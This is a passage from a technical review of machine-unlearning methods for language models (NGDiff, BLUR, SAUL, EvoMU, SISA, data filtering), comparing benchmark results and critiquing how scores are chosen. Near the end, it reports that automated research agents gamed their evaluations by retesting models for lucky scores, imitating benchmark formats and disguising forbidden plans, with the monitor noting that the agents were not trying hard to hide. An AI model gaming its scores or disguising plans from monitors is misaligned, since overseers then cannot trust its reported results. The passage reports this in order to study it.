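Entesari and colleagues question whether training should lower the retain loss. The original model already predicts the retain set well, so the developer only needs to keep the loss where it is. Lowering it further may fit the model too closely to the particular examples in that set, and it makes the conflict with forgetting needlessly harder. They instead set a limit on the retain loss and ignore the loss when it is below that limit.

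### Setting the balance during training

Several recent methods adjust the balance at every step instead of fixing λ in advance. They differ in what they treat as the goal and what they treat as a limit.

| Method | Training lowers | Limit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGDiff | Both losses | None | None |
| BLUR | Retain loss | Forget loss must be at its minimum | None |
| Primal-dual unlearning | Forget loss | Retain loss at most ε | The user sets ε |
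| SAUL | Retain loss | Cross-entropy on the forget set at least α | The user sets α |

NGDiff (normalized gradient difference), by Jin and colleagues, divides each gradient by its own length before adding them:

direction = g_f/‖g_f‖ + g_r/‖g_r‖

This puts every step in the λ = 1 row of the table above, regardless of the lengths of the two gradients. That row is always inside the window, so a small enough step improves both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

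The method also chooses its own learning rate. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss at the current parameters, one step ahead and one step back along the chosen direction. It fits a parabola through the three values and moves to the bottom. With invented numbers, suppose the retain loss is 0.50 now, 0.46 one step ahead and 0.58 one step back. The parabola through these points is 0.50 − 0.06s + 0.02s², where s is the number of steps, and it is lowest at s = 1.5, so the learning rate goes up by half. In symbols, with d for the direction and H for the matrix of the retain loss's curvature, the rule is

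η = (g_r · d) / (dᵀHd)

The fitting avoids any need to compute H, which would be far too large.

On the 20-author TOFU task, NGDiff cut Phi-1.5's score on forgotten answers from 1.00 to 0.02 and left its score on retained answers at 0.75, compared with 0.31 for gradient difference with equal weights. On Mistral, the two scores were 0.01 and 1.00. On Falcon-1B, NGDiff's retained score was 0.43, while a simpler method that rescales the losses instead of the gradients scored 0.52 but was slightly less effective at forgetting. The learning-rate rule accounts for part of the gain. On Phi-1.5, the best fixed rate that Jin and colleagues found gave a retained score of 0.61, compared with 0.75 under the rule. A rate of 10⁻⁵ failed to remove the forgotten answers, and 10⁻⁴ halved the retained score.

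NGDiff has no rule for stopping once the model has forgotten enough. It always scales the forget gradient to length 1, even after the model has lost the material. The learning-rate rule shortens the steps when the retain loss levels off, but it depends on retention alone, so someone still has to decide how long to train. Jin and colleagues also prove, for idealised (convex) losses, that any fixed weight leads to a Pareto-optimal model, meaning neither loss can be improved without worsening the other. They note that a model that has forgotten nothing can also be Pareto-optimal.

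BLUR, the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues, ranks the two goals. Among all the models with the lowest possible forget loss, it looks for the one with the lowest retain loss. At each step it removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, then adds a chosen amount γ of the forget gradient:

direction = γg_f + g_r − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_f‖²) g_f

BLUR gives forgetting priority at every step and improves retention only as far as that priority allows. In the example with unit gradients and a cosine of −0.6, the forget loss falls by γη and the retain loss by (0.64 − 0.6γ)η. At γ = 1, the forget loss falls by 1.00η and the retain loss by only 0.04η. When γ exceeds about 1.07, the retain loss rises.

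Reisizadeh and colleagues give a toy example with a single parameter, θ. The forget loss, |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, is lowest anywhere from −1 to 1, and the retain loss, (θ − 2)², is lowest at 2. The two-level method minimizes the retain loss among the values that minimize the forget loss, so it chooses 1. They use the example to argue that minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses is not equivalent, but the sum is also lowest at 1 as long as the forget loss has a weight of at least 1. In this example, the two-level method only saves having to find a large enough weight.

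On the 20-author TOFU task, BLUR with the NPO loss scored 0.91 on forget quality and 0.55 on utility, compared with 0.08 and 0.51 for NPO. Utility was 0.60 before unlearning. On MUSE's news articles, BLUR scored 29.0 on forgotten articles and 46.7 on retained ones, compared with 33.1 and 55.0 for the retrained reference. But on MUSE's test for signs of past training, BLUR scored 109.5, while the reference scores 0 and the original model −99.8. BLUR was therefore about as far from the reference as the original model was, but in the opposite direction.

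Entesari and colleagues turn the ranking round. Their primal-dual method lowers the forget loss as far as it can while keeping the retain loss below a budget ε, which the user sets. They suggest allowing a chosen percentage above the original model's own retain loss. If that loss is 0.20 and the user accepts a 10% rise, ε is 0.22. After a warm-up with a fixed weight, the program updates λ at every step:

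λ ← max(0, λ + s(R − ε))

where s is a small step size. While the retain loss is over budget, λ grows and retention counts for more. While it is under budget, λ shrinks, and if it reaches zero the training only forgets.

They also replace the forget loss. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the new loss is the squared gap between the highest score and the average. With four tokens scored 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2, the gap is 3 and the loss is 9. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when all the scores are equal and the model gives every token the same probability.

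The next table gives some of their results for Llama 3.2 3B after it was trained to forget 20 TOFU authors. Utility and forget success range from 0 to 1, and fluency is a language model's rating out of 10.

| | Utility | Forget success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.66 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| Retrained reference | 0.65 | 0.69 | 9.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.53 | 0.58 | 8.2 |
| NPO | 0.51 | 0.68 | 9.3 |
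| RMU | 0.64 | 0.56 | 9.5 |
| Primal-dual | 0.68 | 0.91 | 7.8 |

The primal-dual method has the best utility and by far the highest forget success. But it also scores far above the retrained reference on forget success, even though that model has never seen the authors to be forgotten. An ordinary model makes a fluent guess when asked about an unknown author, whereas this one often becomes incoherent. Entesari and colleagues treat the drop in fluency as a by-product of successful forgetting, but it means the method went too far if the retrained reference is the standard. The other methods all ran with λ = 1, so tuning might improve their results.

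On MUSE's news articles, the same method lowered Llama 2 7B's score on retained articles from 0.56 to 0.40, the worst retention of the five methods compared. The budget ε applies to the average cross-entropy on the retain set, and a model can keep this close to its original value but still answer questions less well.

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, put the limit on forgetting instead. Their method lowers the retain loss on condition that the cross-entropy on the forget set, C, reaches a threshold α. (Cross-entropy rises as the model forgets, so here a high value is the aim.) The program keeps a weight ν on forgetting and updates it at every step:

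ν ← max(0, ν + μ(α − C))

For the smallest TOFU task, Choi and colleagues used α = 10 and μ = 0.001. In one step, ν grows by 0.008 if C is 2 and shrinks by 0.002 if C is 12. Forgetting therefore continues after C passes 10, until ν falls to zero. The program then skips the forget step and trains only on the retain set until C drops below 10 and ν starts to grow again. Mathematicians call this scheme an augmented Lagrangian.

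SAUL also evaluates the forget loss at slightly altered parameters, choosing the alteration that would bring back the most forgotten text, so the condition must also hold for nearby models. Choi and colleagues caution that this alone does not protect the model against hostile prompts or relearning.

In the smallest TOFU task, with two forgotten authors and Llama 3.2 1B, removing the controller lowered the combined score for accuracy on retained authors, real authors and world facts from 72.8 to 57.3. Nearly all of the drop came from real authors, where accuracy was 71% with the controller and 41% without it, compared with 81% for the original model. Stopping in time seems to protect knowledge close to the target. Adding the same controller to three other methods raised the combined score by 2 to 5 points.

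On the task of forgetting 20 authors, SAUL scored 76.9, about the same as the primal-dual method's 77.1. A competing method with the controller added scored 82.0. The controller was useful on this task too, but it worked better with the competing method than with the rest of SAUL's design.

Comparing methods across these papers is risky. Reisizadeh et al. and Entesari et al. both ran gradient difference on MUSE's news articles with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the model kept 41% of its score on retained articles in one paper and 87% in the other. That gap is larger than most differences between methods in either paper.

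### Choosing the threshold and the loss

Automatic balancing reduces tuning. NGDiff needs neither a λ nor a learning rate, and it mostly achieves better combinations of forgetting and retention than fixed weights do. With SAUL, much of the tuning moves to the threshold α. Choi and colleagues searched values between 5 and 30 on TOFU, training a model for each, and kept settings that reduced the overlap with forgotten answers to about 0.03 while preserving retention. They chose 10 for all three TOFU tasks, but 55 for the Harry Potter books in MUSE and 0.0015 for WMDP, where the forget loss is on a different scale. A developer couldn't have guessed these values from the request. α stands in for a limit on a test score, and Choi and colleagues chose that limit themselves. They leave automatic selection of the threshold to future work.

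An appendix to SAUL describes a version in which α is the share, from 0 to 1, of forget answers that the model must fail to reproduce exactly. This α would be easier to interpret and set, but an answer with one changed word counts as a failure even if it still reveals the fact.

When a retrained reference exists, it could supply the threshold for how much to forget. Choi and colleagues describe their principle as forgetting "enough, but no more than necessary", yet on questions about the forgotten Harry Potter books their model scored 0.8, while the retrained reference scored 28.9. Some answers can be guessed without having read the books. The unlearned model's score on retained knowledge fell from 66.9 to 48.3, and a less demanding threshold might have prevented some of that loss. Capability removal usually has no such reference, so someone has to decide how much remaining knowledge is acceptable.

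The choice of loss can matter more than how the losses are balanced. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran BLUR on WMDP with two different pairs of losses. Both pairs removed nearly all the hazardous knowledge that the test can detect, leaving Zephyr at about 27% on biology and cybersecurity, close to guessing. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 48.4% with the NPO loss, but only to 57.0% with the RMU losses. Some automated systems, such as EvoMU, therefore search for the loss itself.

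A low forget loss may also fail to show that the knowledge is gone. When Choi and colleagues reran BLUR on the smallest TOFU task, they reproduced its published forget quality, a statistical test that showed a good match with the retrained reference. Yet GPT-5.1 judged that the model still answered 36% of the forget questions correctly.

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) objects to any loss that trains directly on the text to be forgotten. Lowering the probability of particular words can distort how the model uses them in unrelated contexts. It can also leak the answer, because a model that almost never picks the right option in a multiple-choice question reveals which option is right.

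Partial model collapse trains the model to forget using its own replies. For each forget question, the program samples several answers, favours one that differs from what the original model would have written, and trains on it. Over many rounds, the model's answers drift away from the original ones, and the program never needs the correct answer. On TOFU, with three models of different sizes, this gave better trade-offs between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO. But the objective still has a weight λ that balances forgetting against retention, and someone has to write the scoring rule for replacement answers.

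## How a system searches for its own unlearning method

The loss that works best on one removal task often works badly on another, and a developer with many requests can't design a new one by hand each time. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a language model to design the losses instead. The system writes losses as short programs, trains a model with each one, scores the results and rewrites the best. This automates the choice of method, but the choice then depends on how the results are scored.

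### The search

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, writes the losses. Each loss must be a Python function of four quantities. *f* and *r* are the average log-probabilities per token that the model being trained gives to the forget text and the retained text, and *f₀* and *r₀* are the same averages for the original model. The function returns one number, which training tries to lower, and a comment in the code sets the length of training.

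The search runs in three rounds:

1. Qwen writes 10 losses. The program trains a copy of the target model with each and scores the results.
2. The program picks the best five and asks Qwen for five revisions of each, which gives 25 new losses to train and score.
3. It picks the best three of those and asks for ten revisions of each, which gives 30 more.

For each revision, Qwen receives the old loss, the record of its training run and all its test results. Each run is short because the program trains only LoRA adapters, small additions to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The search takes 10 to 20 hours on two A100 processors for 65 candidates, or roughly 9 to 18 minutes each.

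The score that decides which losses survive is

score = ½ × utility + ½ × forgetting

The forgetting score averages measures such as how little the model's answers overlap with the answers it is meant to forget and how low a probability it assigns to those answers. A loss function that crashes scores zero.

Many of Qwen's proposals are poor. One of the first ten penalises (f − f₀)², which holds the forget text at its original probability and so works against forgetting. A few losses in a larger sample reward the model for making the forget text more likely, which contradicts Qwen's instructions. Batorski and Swoboda found none that did this in the final round, so selection seems to remove them reliably. They also sampled up to 50 losses without revising them. On TOFU's task of forgetting ten authors, the best of these roughly matched the best earlier methods, and the full search improved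 utility further.

### The losses it found

These are the winning losses for the five tasks:

| Task | Loss | Training |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 authors | 1.2(f − f₀) + (r₀ − r) | 7 passes |
| TOFU, 20 authors | exp(f − f₀) − 0.6 exp(r − r₀) | 8 passes |
| MUSE, news | 0.35 min(f − r, 1) | 8 passes |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | 0.7f − r + 0.3 max(r₀ − r, 0) | 8 passes |
| WMDP, biology | 1.5(f − f₀) − (r − r₀) | 300 steps |

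The losses in the first and last rows are gradient difference, one of the oldest methods in the field, with a particular weight. Batorski and Swoboda present the losses in the table as new and argue that comparing the model with the original one, through f₀ and r₀, keeps training stable. But in these two rows the comparison only adds a constant to the loss, because the original model doesn't change during training, and adding a constant doesn't change the gradient. Without it, the losses are 1.2f − r for TOFU and 1.5f − r for WMDP.

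The Harry Potter loss is also gradient difference, but the weight on retention rises from 1 to 1.3 whenever the model predicts retained text less well than the original model did. The news loss is gradient difference with equal weights, except that it switches off when the forget text is much more predictable than the retained text.

Only the loss for 20 authors has a really different shape. Its pull on a forget example fades as the example becomes less probable, much as it does in NPO. Its pull on retained examples fades in the same way, so the most damaged ones get the least protection. If the model's probability per token for a retained answer falls to half its original value, the pull to restore that answer also falls by half.

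The search still improved utility on the ten-author task, where standard gradient difference left a utility of 0.56 and EvoMU's version left 0.65. The two losses have the same form, so the improvement must have come from the weight, the length of training or some other setting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* that careful tuning could make variants of gradient ascent outperform many newer methods. Batorski and Swoboda checked whether tuning could explain their results, but they tuned SimNPO, a simplified NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, rather than gradient difference.

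### More forgetting than the retrained reference

These are the results for ten authors with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| | Overlap with forgotten answers | Probability of forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Retrained reference | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
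| EvoMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

EvoMU has the best utility of the unlearning methods and nearly the strongest possible forgetting. But the retrained reference still shares 39% of its wording with the correct answers, because a wrong answer in ordinary English repeats the author's name and common words. An overlap of zero suggests that the model no longer writes ordinary answers to these questions. A plain average of the figures in the table gives EvoMU about 0.82 and the retrained reference about 0.68. A search that maximises such a score will therefore prefer EvoMU's result to the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to imitate.

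On the 20-author task, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an overlap of 0.04, a probability of 0.00 and a utility of 0.58 after EvoMU. The retrained reference had 0.38, 0.12 and 0.59. In their check on tuning, Batorski and Swoboda tried 48 settings of SimNPO, and one gave 0.38, 0.09 and 0.59, almost the same as the reference. They conclude that even the best SimNPO runs are well below EvoMU, which is true only if forgetting more than the reference counts as better. If the aim is to match the reference, a simple grid search found a better model than EvoMU did, with fewer training runs.

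Utility can also barely change when a model's answers about retained authors get much worse. When Batorski and Swoboda repeated the ten-author search with every candidate trained for ten passes, the winning model's overlap with correct answers about retained authors was 0.66, compared with 0.90 in the main run, while utility fell only from 0.65 to 0.63. Letting the search choose the length of training, as in the main run, clearly helped.

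The headline utility is also at the top of the range. Five searches with different random seeds gave utilities between 0.61 and 0.65. The mean, 0.63, is still better than the older methods in the table.

### One score, two acceptable models

On WMDP, Batorski and Swoboda tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They searched for a loss tailored to this task and also tested the loss from the ten-author TOFU task unchanged. They report forgetting as one minus accuracy, so complete removal scores 0.75, the result of guessing at random among four answer choices.

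| | Forgetting (1 − accuracy) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Gradient difference | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| EvoMU, tailored loss | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| EvoMU, loss from TOFU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The tailored loss reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous questions to the level of guessing, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. With the TOFU loss, the model still answered 33% of the hazardous questions correctly, 8 points above guessing, and its MMLU score fell by only 3 points. A safety team worried about bioweapons might insist on the first model, and a hospital that wants a useful assistant might prefer the second.

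An equal-weight score has to rank one above the other, and the order depends on details that few people would check. The next table averages forgetting and utility in three reasonable ways. It is only an illustration, because EvoMU normalises its measurements before averaging them.

| Way of averaging | Tailored loss | Loss from TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| The raw figures | 0.640 | 0.645 |
| Forgetting as a share of the way to guessing, MMLU as a share of its original value | 0.908 | 0.894 |
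| The same, but counting only the part of MMLU above guessing | 0.850 | 0.879 |

The winner changes twice. An automated system would return one of the two models without showing how close the choice was or how much the models differ. This is the conflict between utility and safety, the second of the three tensions in Barez and colleagues' claim. Automation settles it with a scaling rule.

There is also some doubt about the forgetting scores. According to EvoMU's appendix, the forget set consists of the biology questions that Li and colleagues held back for testing, and the same questions are used to measure forgetting. If the model is trained and tested on the same questions, a chance-level score shows that it no longer picks the right answers to them, but is weaker evidence that it has lost the rest of its knowledge of biology.

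EvoMU's losses can't use a model's internal activations, so the search could never have found strong methods like RMU, which is also missing from the WMDP comparison. Using RMU and expert-chosen papers, Zhu and colleagues removed nearly as much from Llama 3 and kept MMLU at 60%, well above the 53% left by EvoMU's tailored loss, though their setup differed in other ways.

### When the loss moves to another task

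The ten-author loss worked reasonably well on the 20-author task and on WMDP, but badly on the long texts in MUSE. In the table below, a perfect result would match the retrained reference in every column.

| | Recites forgotten text | Answers about forgotten text | Sign of past training | Answers about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| News: tailored loss | 18.6 | 51.2 | 4.4 | 48.0 |
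| News: loss from TOFU | 42.2 | 64.2 | −99.8 | 50.5 |
| Potter: retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Potter: tailored loss | 0.0 | 7.3 | −27.3 | 53.6 |
| Potter: loss from TOFU | 40.0 | 28.2 | −52.7 | 46.8 |

On news, the TOFU loss removed some recitation but almost nothing else. The tailored loss did far better, and its result on the hidden sign of past training is impressive given that NPO and SimNPO scored 109 and 73. But the model could still answer many questions about the articles it was meant to forget. On Harry Potter, the model trained with the tailored loss forgot more than the reference, and its score on retained text fell by a fifth from the original model's 67.0.

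Batorski and Swoboda think that MUSE needs different losses because it tests long passages and hidden signs of training. That is plausible, though in gradient difference, a fixed weight that works for one model often fails for another even on the same task. In either case, an automated system can't keep using one good loss. It would have to repeat the search for each new kind of request, or have some way to tell which old loss fits.

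### A property the score never measured

To test for relearning, Batorski and Swoboda took the WMDP models unlearned with EvoMU, NPO and SimNPO and trained each for 1,000 steps on a fifth of the forget set. The NPO and SimNPO models recovered the hazardous knowledge quickly. EvoMU's model hardly changed for about 800 steps but then recovered it too, and all three finished at similar levels.

Batorski and Swoboda take this as evidence that EvoMU forgets more thoroughly. A delay of 800 steps might stop someone who retrains the model casually for another purpose, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can train for longer. The score didn't include resistance to relearning, so the search didn't select for it. This loss happened to be resistant on this one task, and a second search could return a loss with the same score and no resistance. To get resistance reliably, the developer would have to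 add a relearning test to the score and run it on every candidate.

### Picking one configuration

Any method with adjustable settings produces a range of models, and someone has to decide which one represents it. The rule they use can change which method wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that method A can remove 95% of the target and keep 50% utility, or remove 80% and keep 62%. Method B can remove 90% and keep 55%, or remove 70% and keep 64%. If the rule is to remove as much as possible while keeping at least 60% utility, A wins because it removes 80% and B removes 70%. If the rule is to keep as much utility as possible while removing at least 85%, B wins because it keeps 55% and A keeps 50%.

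Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) warn in *Forget What Comes Next* that this makes published rankings unreliable. They cite a finding by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, that the selection rule can change which method looks best. Dorna and colleagues, who built the shared evaluation software that EvoMU uses, ranked SimNPO first of eight methods but noted limitations in their ranking procedure.

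One way around the problem is to make the models equal on one goal before comparing them on the other. Wang and colleagues blend the parameters of each unlearned model with those of the original, adjusting the mixture until every method retains the same amount, and then compare how much each has removed. In their example, gradient ascent initially removed more than NPO, but NPO retained more, so neither was clearly better. Once retention was equal, NPO removed more.

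Shkabrii and colleagues instead plotted each method's whole frontier between forgetting and utility and measured the area under it. An area of 1 means a method reaches the target with no loss of utility. They tried about 2,400 settings in total, which took roughly 2,000 H100 hours. Their own method, PINT, trains the model so that its internal state carries as little information as possible about the next word of the forget text. PINT's area averaged 0.95 over eight benchmarks, and none of the six older methods averaged above 0.90.

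Even a complete frontier depends on the measure of forgetting. On MUSE's news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained reference. When the test was word-for-word recitation, PINT matched the reference and kept 91% of its utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. On this task, a search for a method that stops recitation would therefore find one that loses much less utility than a search for a method that removes the facts.

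Some measures are also rather weak. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without it, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. Word overlap, one of the forgetting measures in EvoMU's score, reached 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if one model is picked at random from each group, word overlap ranks the two correctly about four times in five.

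Utility measures can also miss damage to knowledge they don't test. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then had it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Two unlearning methods, RMU and PINT, both reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. A broad exam like MMLU contains no questions about these people, so a search that used it to measure utility could have chosen either method.

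A model's utility score can rise after unlearning for reasons that have little to do with keeping knowledge. EvoMU's ten-author model scored 0.65, up from the original's 0.62, even though its answers about retained authors got slightly worse. Most of the gain came from questions about real authors, on a measure of how strongly the model prefers right answers to wrong ones. Gradient difference scored even higher on that measure despite badly damaging the retained knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues cap utility at 100% of the original model's, which removes the reward for such gains.

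### What people still supplied

EvoMU finds losses without a human in the loop, as Batorski and Swoboda say, but people set up everything around that loop. They chose the forget and retain sets and all the measures of forgetting and utility, and they gave the two goals equal weight. They also decided which four quantities a loss could use, and told Qwen which way each should push and what to change if forgetting or utility was too low. They set the learning rate too, making it twice as high for Harry Potter as for the other tasks.

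EvoMU automates the form of the loss, its constants and the length of training. It returns the best of its 65 candidates even if none is good enough, so a person still has to check the model and decide whether to use it.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

The best evidence that automated search can work on a larger scale comes from a related problem, training bad behaviour out of models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), from another group at Anthropic, reports agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

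The largest study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August 2026. Its agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and invented facts. Each agent ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, and five agents worked on a problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on. Unlike EvoMU, the agents could use almost any training method, but couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test data.

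The score also differed from EvoMU's. For each of three to five safety benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. General ability did not count towards the score, but a method failed if it clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

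The agents improved the score on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. Variety in the tests seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise one benchmark at a time, as EvoMU does, the improvement did not carry over to others.

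For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The humans had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. This difference matters a great deal because the score falls to zero if one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

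Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value by chance. The best of EvoMU's 65 is also inflated, but less so.

In its own summary, Anthropic reports a more striking result for deception, where the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap and six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. It treats the result mainly as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

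The ability check could miss substantial drops in score, a weakness that an unlearning system could easily share. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score was entirely below the original model's. With 200 test prompts and a score around 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the two stop overlapping only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Instruction-following fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet every winning method passed. Catching a 3-point drop with the same rule would take about 3,600 prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

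Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had retested the same model to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods won. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. EvoMU offers fewer ways to cheat, since Qwen can only write a formula.

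The success of these agents doesn't transfer directly to unlearning, which has to remove knowledge as well as change behavior. Training a model not to flatter its users succeeds when the flattery stops, whatever remains inside the model. To prevent jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the part of the model's internal state that controls refusal. A search for unlearning methods could also raise its score by making the model refuse, unless the score included tests for knowledge that the model still holds but no longer shows.

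## What more thorough removal costs in computation

Retraining a model without the unwanted data removes that data's influence completely but takes a lot of computation. The alternatives change different parts of the system and require computation at different times.

| Approach | What it changes | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Every weight | At each request |
| Sharded training | The weights of some sub-models | At each request and each query |
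| Filtering | The training data | Before training |
| Localization | A reserved group of weights | During training |
| Distillation | The weights of a new model | After unlearning |
| Filtering the answers | Nothing in the model | At each query |

### Retraining all or part of the model

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10²² operations. An unlearning run over ten million tokens takes 1/200,000 as many. Developers accept approximate unlearning despite its faults because of this gap.

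In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues published a compromise called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated). The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the sub-model that was trained on it. With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, and the unlearning is exact.

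The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. Each random deletion misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so *k* deletions affect 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ) shards on average:

| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |

Handling the 50 deletions one at a time would take 50 shard retrainings, which is two and a half times the work of retraining everything once.

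SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training data one at a time, and saves a copy of the sub-model after each stage. A deletion in the seventh slice then requires repeating only the seventh and later stages. If there are ten slices and every stage makes the same number of passes over the data so far, a random deletion takes on average 70% of the computation needed to retrain the shard. This reduces the computation for a single deletion from 5% of a full retraining to 3.5%.

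Sharding weakens the model because each sub-model learns from only part of the data. *FUNU* (Li, Ye and Hu, 2025) compares image classifiers trained with and without sharding. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a single model classified 81% of new images correctly, compared with about 51% for a version with five shards. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 47% and about 11%. Other training settings may have differed between the two experiments, so sharding may not explain the whole gap.

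Sharding works poorly for language models for the same reason, and every query would have to run through all 20 sub-models. It also does little to help remove a capability, because papers on a subject like virology would be spread over every shard, and removing the subject would mean retraining every sub-model.

Li and colleagues try to save work by skipping some deletions. Their example is a recommendation system that has learned from the purchases of a customer called Amy. Ten other customers have similar records, so removing hers would hardly change the system. Their program, FUNU, looks for such cases in three steps:

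1. It runs every training image through the original model and measures how similar each pair of images is in the model's last layer but one.
2. It trains a second model for a single pass over the data. Images that this barely trained model already classifies correctly probably have many close neighbours, so FUNU uses them to decide how similar two images must be and how many neighbours are enough.
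3. It skips a deletion if enough similar images of the same class will remain in the training data.

FUNU skipped 56% of random deletions on average. In a test with five shards of ten slices each, 50 deletions would have required retraining 40 to 47 of the 50 slices, depending on the dataset. FUNU reduced this to 25 to 36. Across all tests with SISA, it reduced the number of slices retrained by 31% and the running time by 24%.

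On CIFAR-100, the shortcut did not fully remove the influence of the images to be forgotten. A model trained with the skipped images still in its data correctly classified 55% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 44% for a model retrained without any of them. Both scored 47% on new images. The first step also compares every image with every other, which takes 2.5 billion comparisons for 50,000 images and would take 10¹⁸ for a billion web documents.

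Skipping Amy's request also creates a legal difficulty, because the model has still learned from data she asked the company to remove. If her data has only a small effect on the model's behaviour, the model may satisfy a statistical definition of unlearning, but the company couldn't truthfully tell her that it had retrained without her records. If the ten similar customers later leave too, removing her data becomes necessary, so the system would have to keep checking her skipped request.

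### Keeping the knowledge out, or separate, from the start

For capability removal, a developer can instead filter out the dangerous documents before training. Running a model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the computation needed to train on it. Running a 100-million-parameter classifier on all two trillion tokens in the example above would add about 0.5% to the training computation. A 7-billion-parameter model would classify the documents more accurately but add 33%. Using the small classifier on everything and the large model only on the 1% it flagged would add about 0.8% in total, so a more precise filter doesn't have to take much more computation.

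*Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering training data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A filtered model retains much less of the subject than an unlearned one, so an attacker has to teach it almost from the beginning. This takes more data and computation, but a determined attacker with a good collection of papers could still do it. Filtering also doesn't stop a capable model from using a dangerous paper that someone pastes into the prompt.

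Filtering training data adds little computation only if developers know what to filter before training begins. If a safety team discovers a new danger after release, developers have to retrain the whole model to filter out the relevant data. They also need a second full training run if some users need a version that keeps the knowledge.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative called knowledge localization. The model learns the dangerous subject, but training confines the knowledge to weights that the developer can later remove. One method blocks part of the gradient, so that a training example labeled "virology" changes only a reserved group of weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

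A single training run can then supply a model with the knowledge and another without it. The developer still has to label the data, and the reserved weights take up capacity that the general model could have used. Labelling mistakes have a different effect than in filtering. An unlabelled virology paper can change any of the weights, but the general weights have less to learn from it if the reserved ones already predict such text well. How well the model resists relearning depends on how completely the knowledge stayed in the reserved weights, because an attacker can use any that leaked into the general weights to help recover the rest.

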